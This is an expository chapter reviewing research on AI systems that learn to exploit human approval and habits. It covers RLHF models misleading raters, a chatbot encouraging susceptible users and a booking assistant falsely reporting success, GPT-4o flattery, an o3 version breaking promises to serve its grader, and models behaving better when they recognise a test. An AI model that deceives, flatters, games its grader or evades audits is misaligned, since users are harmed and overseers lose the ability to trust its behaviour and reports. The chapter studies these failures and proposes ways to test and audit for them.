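An AI agent that asks for permission before every step gives people one more prompt to get used to. If nearly all its requests are harmless, many users will probably learn to approve them without reading them. They may then approve a request that could do real damage just as quickly.

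## How training on approval finds the habits of raters and users

If a company trains an AI agent on its users' approvals, an action that a user approves unread earns the same reward as one the user checked. The agent can therefore learn to exploit the habit of approving without reading, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

Companies train most chatbots partly on approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

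1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these picks. It gives each answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

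The reward model is a learner model of the raters, and the chatbot is trained against it much as the adversary in the two-square task was trained against a model of people. The difference is that the chatbot is trained to win approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is right, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and how the reward model scores it. Raters use heuristics, and earlier research cited in the paper found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that predicts approval well will reproduce these mistakes in its scores.

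### Quality and tone in a small example

Suppose that raters score answers like this:

rating = quality + 0.5 × confidence

The developers' penalty allows four units of change. One unit can raise quality by 0.2 points if the chatbot learns to check its facts, or confidence by 1 point if it learns to drop the word "perhaps".

| Where the four units go | Quality | Confidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
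| Checking facts | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Sounding confident | 0 | +4 | +2.0 |
| Sounding confident, if each point costs 0.1 of quality | −0.4 | +4 | +1.6 |

Training favors whatever raises the rating most, so it makes the chatbot sound confident, even in the last row, where the answers get worse. Whether it changes the tone or the facts depends on the raters' bonus for confidence and how much effort each change takes. If raters had more time and their bonus fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a unit of effort on tone would add only 0.1 to the rating, and training would improve the facts instead. It would also improve the facts once the answers could not sound any more confident.

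Chatbots often learn surface features easily because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what some of their attempts already contain. Almost any chatbot sometimes writes a confident sentence, but a weak one rarely solves a hard problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agreement with the user. According to the summary of this mechanism in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn high rewards, training strengthens that link.

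*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* adds that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a rater's choice does not record the reasons for it. This seems too strong a claim about raters' preference for long answers, since developers can estimate that preference and subtract it. The claim is more plausible for raters' preference for agreement, because an AI system should agree with a user who is right.

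### What raters miss in three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a language model better at convincing people without making it better at its task. In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged work the model had produced before and after RLHF. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them.

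| Task and source of reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong work approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from a similar task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained model's work, so they had not become lazier.

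The programming task shows most clearly how training can find a rater's habit. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, wrong programs often passed all of the raters' own tests, although training had not used those tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the programs improved and misled people far less often.

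The results for questions were less general than they seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (pieces of words), which they estimate removed information needed for the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model received none of the passage. When they reran the original set-up, the language model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

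Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it argue before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters cannot check everything either.

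Both findings fit the small example. When most of the passage was missing, no amount of training could improve quality much, so only persuasiveness was left to improve. Giving correct answers was an easy enough way to earn approval when the whole passage was there. The original study still shows that real people approved more wrong answers after training, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result has held up somewhat better. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense ones, but nobody has tested how much this mattered.

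### Learning which users to please

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think user feedback is more dangerous than feedback from paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A user reveals a good deal in conversation and may then press the thumbs-up button, so the chatbot can learn to adapt its answers to that user.

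Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of these users approved of encouragement and the rest of sound advice. Even when only 2 percent approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

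An AI system can gain approval by targeting even a small group of susceptible users. Suppose that sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible ones.

| Policy, if 2% of users are susceptible | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone soundly | 78.8% |
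| Encourage only the susceptible | 80.2% |

The company would see approval rise by 1.4 percentage points, with nothing in the total to show where the increase came from.

A booking assistant in the same study learned to exploit users' assumption of good faith. Its booking tool always failed, but users could not see this, so the assistant told them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

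No real users took part, and the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond, so the study doesn't measure how many people are susceptible or how strongly they would reward bad advice. It does show that training can find susceptible users if they exist. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

Something similar, though much less targeted, happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate it instead of improving its answers.

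OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the small example, this would be like increasing the bonus for agreeing. The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' approval. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

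This is the best evidence from a real product that training on approval can teach a chatbot to flatter users, but it does not isolate the cause because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker compared the chatbot's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found differences that might have contributed to the flattery.

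Later research has found sycophancy in more settings but has not settled why it occurs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* lists studies from 2025 that observed it in medical conversations, political questions and mathematical proofs, and in long exchanges where users kept pressing. It notes that such studies describe the behaviour without identifying a mechanism, and it proposes one. It also cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF.

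### When a platform mistakes impulse for preference

Many systems learn from what people do next instead of from ratings. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that learns this way to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl to be kind, but the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

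Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, such as a video, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. The item also triggers the impulse to take the next one with probability *p*, whatever the considered self wants. An item is worth *v* to the considered self while it is still interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages are

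items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time when she cannot stop. In the table, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
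| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that counts only the items viewed cannot tell the last two rows apart. If *p* rises above its value in the third row, the considered self stays away and viewing drops to zero, like a user who quits "cold turkey" after months of heavy use. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. This is true even if the platform aims only to make her happy and uses viewing to measure her happiness.

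Content that is hard to stop watching can also be better content. If *v* rises with *p*, a moderate increase in both can benefit the user, but the setting that maximises viewing still leaves her with nothing.

The model assumes that users accurately predict the benefit of a visit, so on average no user is worse off for visiting. This is probably optimistic, given the coffee drinkers who underrated their own habit. If *p* is 0.95 in the original content and a user thinks it is 0.8, she keeps coming back because she expects a benefit of 6, but she loses 9 on an average visit. Her case is closer to exploitation than to temptation because she does not know how strong the habit is.

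### Changing what people want

A system can also earn more approval by changing what people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him a believer, so it gains 100 points each time after that. If the system maximises Bob's total approval, scored by what he wants at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

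Making the system short-sighted does not always help. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, even where one that plans further ahead might not. Scoring the system by Bob's original preferences avoids the conversion, but if he is already a believer when training starts, the system has an incentive to keep him one. Standard RLHF has a related problem because raters judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can score higher by using the answer to change their standards.

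Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. One of them allows only actions that leave the person no worse off than if the system did nothing, judged by every set of preferences he might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

This is also a problem for the definition of exploitation used here. If Bob is glad he found the conspiracies, there is no single answer, by his own considered standards, to whether he is worse off. His earlier self's objection seems to deserve some weight, especially if the system changed him because a believer is easier to please. But the same mathematics could describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music, and most people would not want to rule out that kind of teaching.

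### Does a model serve its grader or its users?

A chatbot can learn to flatter without any notion of who is scoring it, or it might learn to work out what the scorer wants and supply it. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as the scorer rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the scorer.

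They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy read the reverse. If the copies then write code in different styles, the size of the difference shows whose preference counts for more:

pull of the grader = rate of a style when the grader likes it and users do not − rate when users like it and the grader does not

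The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the models grew during the run, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The models' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

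They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then got a task that tempted it to use it. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

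On these tasks, training moved the model towards serving its grader. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not finished products. The grader was a program, so the study does not show that o3 exploited anybody's habits. Although nobody has tested this directly, a model that serves its grader might not need the slow trial and error that taught Wen and colleagues' model about simple tests. If it read that raters rarely check references, it could start inventing references at once.

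### Whose ends the behaviour serves

A company may want its system to exploit people. Dezfouli and colleagues chose the target of their adversarial system in advance, and it worked on human participants. Some firms sell ready-made dark patterns to shops, which is almost certainly deliberate. There is less evidence of intent for trained chatbots, since it is unclear whether the makers of companion apps wanted their chatbots to press users to stay when they say goodbye.

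The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of flattery arising by accident from the training signal. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the flattery contradicted the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, although users had seemed to like it. But if a firm discovers that flattery keeps subscribers and decides to leave it in, the flattery becomes a goal, and the firm is responsible for it.

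There is much less evidence of a model exploiting people for a goal of its own. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this. It shows that a model can have such a goal, but researchers had put the goal there deliberately. The therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues sometimes wrote in its private reasoning about manipulating users, but nearly always described this as being for their own good. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, as with the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings.

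The o3 experiments also do not settle whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues note that their method cannot tell these motives apart, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards as long as they believe it is watching.

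## How to test whether an AI system exploits habits

An experimenter can test whether a model exploits habits without determining the model's motives. But most existing tests cover only part of the definition used here. The cheapest tests grade a chatbot's replies to a fixed list of prompts and involve no people.

### Grading replies to scripted prompts

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for dark patterns in the replies of 14 language models from five companies. They wrote sample prompts by hand, had language models generate more like them, and reviewed the results to get 660 prompts in six categories. Each model answered each prompt once. Three of the 14 models then judged whether each answer contained the dark pattern being tested, and human experts checked a sample of the judgements.

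| Category | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to make friends with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or other harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Posing as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
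| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average was 48 percent, and individual models ranged from 30 to 61 percent. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so these rates do not show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use. The grading was also somewhat biased, since Google's model, one of the three graders, flagged less brand bias in answers from Google's models than the other two did.

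Only some of the categories have much to do with habits. One prompt asks for an article on why extreme fasting is healthy. A model that writes it may do harm, but it doesn't exploit a habit of the person who asked. The user retention category is more closely related to habits. In one of its prompts, a user tells the chatbot that it seems friendly and asks whether they could talk every day. A model fails if it replies that it would be delighted.

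*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories, nearly 40 models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average rate was 28.2 percent in Chinese and 28.9 percent in English. These rates do not show that chatbots have improved, because the prompts, categories and graders were different, and the researchers left out replies in which a model refused to answer on safety grounds. The rate for user retention was still above 70 percent in both languages. The rate was 17.8 percent for *asymmetry abuse*, a new category that covers cases where a user admits to knowing little about a subject and the model recommends what suits its developer or a third party.

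Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu and colleagues describe the effect of reasoning as mixed, but it seems to have helped a little in their published averages. The rate fell by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points in all four models that they tested both with and without it. They also checked the written reasoning of ten models for *credibility hijacking*, or presenting the reasoning so that users overrate the answer, and *sophistry*, or using fallacies or selective evidence. Each averaged about 27 percent, though credibility hijacking ranged from 4 to 60 percent across models. Many people probably take written reasoning as a sign of care, and these faults could exploit that habit, but the researchers did not test whether the reasoning convinced anybody.

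Language made little difference on average but a large difference for some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had a rate of 30 percent in Chinese and 37 percent in English, while Claude Opus 4, an American model, had 18 percent in Chinese and 12 percent in English. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do worse in languages that are scarcer in their training data. The Chinese GLM models don't fit this pattern, since their rates in English were about the same as in Chinese or slightly lower. Some differences may also come from translation, because the researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese first.

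Small differences between models can also come from mistakes in running a test. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated another scripted test, which measured how often chatbots recommend a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much as the alternative. They found three software faults that produced no warning, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points.

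### Why a score for text says little about people

A chatbot can use manipulative language without influencing anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both the language and its effects in experiments at Google DeepMind. In some experiments, the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for or against a public policy in conversations with people. With one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With another, they gave it only the hidden goal of persuading people and told it not to deceive them.

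A language model that graded the conversations found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies to the first group and 8.8 percent of replies to the second. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. People were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

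Text is an even poorer guide to whether a system exploits habits. The adversary in the two-square task used no words, so a grader would have had nothing to read. Or suppose a grocery assistant writes, "Shall I order the usual?" The question saves time for a customer who still likes the usual, but it costs money for one who meant to switch to something cheaper and says yes out of habit. To tell these cases apart, a grader would have to know the customer and whether the assistant chose that moment because she tends to agree without thinking.

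Testers can have a language model play the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports such a test of a shopping assistant whose questions could favour a sponsor. In 40 test cases, the sponsored product won 40 percent of the time after neutral questions and 70 percent after a question targeted in the sponsor's favour. The targeted question left 12 of the simulated shoppers with a worse product and none with a better one. The researchers warn that the test does not show how human shoppers would respond.

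Simulated people can also change how the chatbot behaves. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated ones talked differently. Anthropic tested a version of its Mythos 5.1 model that does not refuse harmful requests, and its score for running influence campaigns fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure a model this strong and the targets were simulated.

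Simulated users are a limited test of whether a system exploits habits, because a language model that plays a coffee drinker has not formed a habit by buying the same brand every week for ten years. It may imitate what such people do on average, but a system that learns to steer it may only be learning where the imitation is wrong, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could with its learner model. Simulations are still a good way to find practices worth testing on people, since they cost little and harm nobody.

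### Experiments with people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 adults discuss imaginary decisions with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Half the participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and half made emotional ones, such as how to deal with a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful fitness tracker might be cheap at first but require a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

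The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three assistants. The neutral one had instructions to help. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The table shows how often people's preferred option changed for the worse or for the better.

| Assistant | Financial: worse | Financial: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
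|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The figures for harmful financial shifts come from the paper's detailed results and differ somewhat from those in its abstract.) The first row shows why such a test needs a control group. More than a quarter of the financial choices changed for the worse after a conversation with an assistant meant to help, although "worse" includes a move from one harmful option to another.

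Few people mentioned noticing any influence. In comments on the financial decisions, 13 percent of those with the manipulative assistant and 29 percent of those with the tactical one described signs of it. For the emotional decisions, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. The researchers did not ask about influence directly, so more people may have suspected it.

The experiment shows that an assistant with a hidden goal can change what people say they prefer, but it provides much less evidence about habits. All three assistants had the participant's personality test scores, so comparing them cannot show what effect that information had. Participants also spent no money, and people may act differently when they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers while the rest decided how much of a possible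 £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Neither a conversation with ChatGPT-5.5 nor one with a human adviser changed how much people gave. That advice came with a promise that the study involved no deception, so the result does not contradict the one on hidden goals, but it is a reason to measure choices with real consequences.

Google DeepMind's nine experiments, which offered small bonuses, involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that also argued for one side. Compared with the cards, the chatbot had its largest effects on investment and its smallest on health. In one health comparison, people who talked to a chatbot with no instruction to manipulate were less likely than those who read the cards to become surer of their view. Results in India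 differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a company cannot safely assume that a test in one country predicts the result in another.

These experiments measured whether the chatbot influenced people more than whether it harmed them. For example, participants chose between a steady fund and a risky one, and the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would promote. Someone who moved to the steady fund was not clearly worse off. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company uses such tests to decide whether its models are safe to release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks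 and automated AI research.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute came closer to testing for habit because it lasted a month. In the trial, 3,500 people talked to AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). Over the month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less, like the cinema-goers who kept eating popcorn they disliked. The conversations improved people's mood at the time, so a one-session test would have made the systems look beneficial. The trial does not show that people returned automatically in response to a cue, because loneliness or curiosity could also have brought them back.

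### A test aimed at habit itself

None of these experiments varied what the system knew about a person's habits. Researchers who study attacks on AI systems have paid little attention to the people who use those systems. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on such attacks and found nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. The method below is therefore a proposal, though researchers have already used several of its parts.

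Suppose people shop in an app for a few weeks with money from the experimenters, while the app records their choices. An AI agent then takes over the menu and decides the order of the products, the defaults and the timing of offers. The experimenters randomise both whether the agent can see the person's records and whether it is scored on the person's benefit or on sales of a sponsor's products.

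To make losses measurable, the experimenters tell participants what they need and pay them for meeting those needs. In each of 100 choices, the better of two products earns the participant 10 cents and the worse one earns 6. One of the two always comes from the sponsor, and it is the better one half of the time. The experimenters record the target share, which here is the sponsor's share of the choices, in all four groups. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

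| Agent works for | Sees the records | Target share | Participant's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | No | 55% | $9.00 |
| Participant | Yes | 55% | $9.40 |
| Sponsor | No | 65% | $9.00 |
| Sponsor | Yes | 80% | $8.40 |

Without the records, the sponsor's agent increases the target share by 10 points and costs participants nothing, because they buy the sponsor's product more often both when it is better and when it is worse. With the records, the agent increases the share by another 15 points and participants lose 60 cents. An agent working for the participant uses the same records to earn them 40 cents more, which is accommodation. Measuring only the target share would not have shown that the sponsor's agent was harmless without the records or that the participant's agent helped.

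Each of the four conditions for exploitation needs its own evidence:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The action depends on a learned regularity | Results differ when the agent can see the records |
| The agent chose it for the response | Given similar records, agents with different goals act differently, and the target share follows the goal |
| The person is worse off | The person's pay |
| The person is unaware | Whether they can name the regularity and its use, and whether they choose differently once told |

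Hiding the records tests only whether the agent uses personal habits. An agent trained on other people's choices has still learned what people do on average. To test whether it uses this, the experimenters could shuffle the order of the choices and products in the training records, which removes the patterns, and train a second agent on the shuffled records.

The experimenters should also give some agents another participant's records. An agent without any records may do badly because it lacks an input it needs, whereas one with a stranger's records still has the same amount and kind of information. If the target share in the example fell from 80 to about 65 percent after the swap, the agent must have been relying on the original participant's own habits. (Swapping opponents had a similar effect on the adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues in simulation.) If the share stayed at 80 percent,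 the agent was probably using habits that most participants share. The stranger's habits have to be clearly different from the original participant's, or the swap changes nothing.

None of this shows that the regularity is a habit rather than a considered preference. To test that, the experimenters could announce that a product the person usually buys will earn nothing this week. Someone who understands this and still buys it is probably acting out of habit.

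Measuring awareness is harder because questions can give the answer away. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants described in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, and only then learned of its hidden incentive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a real e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly sponsored a fifth of the titles. They then named the books they thought the system had promoted, and the researchers checked their answers against the list of sponsored titles. Some correct answers will be guesses, so the useful figure is how much more often participants are right than people whose agent had no sponsor. People may also notice manipulation without resisting it, so *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures how well people recognise manipulative messages separately from how often they go along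 with them.

The e-book shoppers also chose again after learning about the sponsorship. If people switch, their first choice probably depended on not knowing about it. If they don't, they may be content with their choice, or the habit may be too strong for the knowledge to matter, as it is for the smoker at the till. Some people will switch just because they are annoyed or think the experimenters expect it. The experimenters should therefore tell people in every group how their agent worked, and compare how many switch.

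### How many people it takes

Suppose that a share *p* of one group chooses the target and the experimenters want to detect a shift of *d*. With *n* people in each group, the difference between two groups varies by chance with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

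*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

| Shift from 50% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1.4 points | about 20,400 |

The last row uses the average effect of the nudges that government teams tested. Few university laboratories could detect an effect that small.

Sabour and colleagues may have missed a moderate effect of psychological tactics. They found that the tactics added nothing to the effect of a hidden goal, but they had only 114 financial decisions in each of the two manipulative groups. According to the formula, that is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more.

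The formula assumes that each person makes one choice. If each makes *m* choices, the number of people needed is

*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) ÷ *m*

Here ρ is the share of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person makes 100 choices and ρ is 0.2, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 333 people per group instead of 1,600. An experimenter who treated every choice as independent would recruit 16 per group and could easily mistake a few people's tastes for an effect of the agent.

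Comparing two effects takes more people than detecting one. To test whether the records raise the target share by 5 points more when the agent works for the sponsor than when it works for the participant, the experimenters need twice as many people in every group. If each person makes one choice, that means 3,200 people per group, or 12,800 in all.

### Testing without harming participants

A test can show that an AI system causes losses only if participants actually lose something. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements, and put only small bonuses at stake. Afterwards, participants had to pass a quiz on what had really happened. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness. Excluding them protected people who might have found the experience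 distressing, but the results leave out some of those who may be easiest to exploit.

In the proposed experiment, participants would lose only money that the experimenters had given them, and the experimenters could repay any losses at the end. Consent is more difficult, because people should know beforehand that an agent may work against them, but they will look out for tricks if they know exactly how. The experimenters could tell them that some details will be withheld until afterwards. Even this warning may make people more careful than they are at home, so the experiment might underestimate the effect.

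A trial is easier to defend if it removes a practice that a company already uses, because nobody in the trial is worse off than before. If the company's chatbot pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, the company can turn these pleas off for a random group and see whether those users leave sooner, sleep better or cancel less often.

### Audits of systems in use

Outside auditors can't usually randomise what a platform does to its users, but they can create their own accounts. For example, they could open two accounts with a shop, always accepting the first offer with one and comparing prices with the other. If the shop then shows the first account worse offers, the auditors have good evidence that its system responds to the habit. They still wouldn't know how many real customers accept such offers or regret them.

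In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to detect steering from logs of real behaviour. Like Dezfouli and colleagues, they train a recurrent network to predict a person's choices, but theirs carries forward only four numbers, so they can work out how it will respond to any input. If someone keeps clicking the left square and getting nothing, the preference the network predicts for that square will drift until it settles at a level they call a *fixed point*.

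The fixed point for one unrewarded square was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. On a log-odds scale, those values correspond to about a 44 percent and a 75 percent chance of choosing the square. People facing the adversary apparently kept preferring the square after it stopped rewarding them. This fits the strategy of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which first got people to prefer the target and then rewarded them less often. The fixed points for rewarded choices in the same task did not change significantly.

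An auditor would fit the network to each user's log and flag anyone whose fixed point lay outside the normal range. George and colleagues also found that a person's pattern in ordinary play predicted how susceptible they would be to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36 percent of people who resisted it had initially shown little preference for either option. This correlation could help an auditor identify users who need protection, or help a company choose whom to target.

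George and colleagues call the method deployable, but the results in their abstracts come from two laboratory tasks, the two-square choice and the go/no-go task. They mention no test on a real platform, where an audit would be harder. A smiley face worth one cent is clearly a reward, but it is much less clear which videos in a feed rewarded the viewer. The auditor also needs to know the normal range for people nobody is steering, and a platform that personalises everything may have no such users. A new job or baby could also shift someone's fixed point. The method could therefore show an auditor where to look, but not whether the system has left anyone worse off.

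A platform could provide the missing comparison by showing a small random group of users menus that are not based on their history. If users with personalised menus spend more than this group and more often say they regret their purchases, the platform has reason to suspect its own system. This would be about half of the proposed experiment, with real purchases and far more people. Regulators with access to the platform's records could also check whether the platform kept a feature after seeing that the extra revenue came from people who were not paying attention.

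### Models that recognise a test

An audit is misleading if the system behaves better for the auditor than for everyone else. For example, a chatbot that seeks its grader's approval could recognise an auditor's scripted prompt and decline to pose as the user's friend, but still pose as a friend to customers. Højmark and colleagues measured this tendency to seek the grader's approval.

Kran and colleagues suggest that developers could use their benchmark to train dark patterns out of models. A model trained this way might learn to treat people better, or it might learn to do so only on prompts that look like the benchmark's, without planning to deceive anyone. Its score would improve in either case, so developers would need new prompts that don't resemble the benchmark's to tell the difference.

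Testers can check whether a chatbot recognises tests by presenting the same situation twice, once as an obvious test and once in messages copied from ordinary use. If the chatbot tries to keep users from leaving only in the second version, it probably behaves well in the first because it looks like a test. If it behaves well in both, the result is less conclusive, because it may have recognised both as tests. Experimenters with access to the model could also adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They could train one copy of a companion chatbot to believe that its grader rewards long conversations and another to believe that its grader rewards letting people leave. If only the first copy pleads with users to stay, the chatbot's good behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader.

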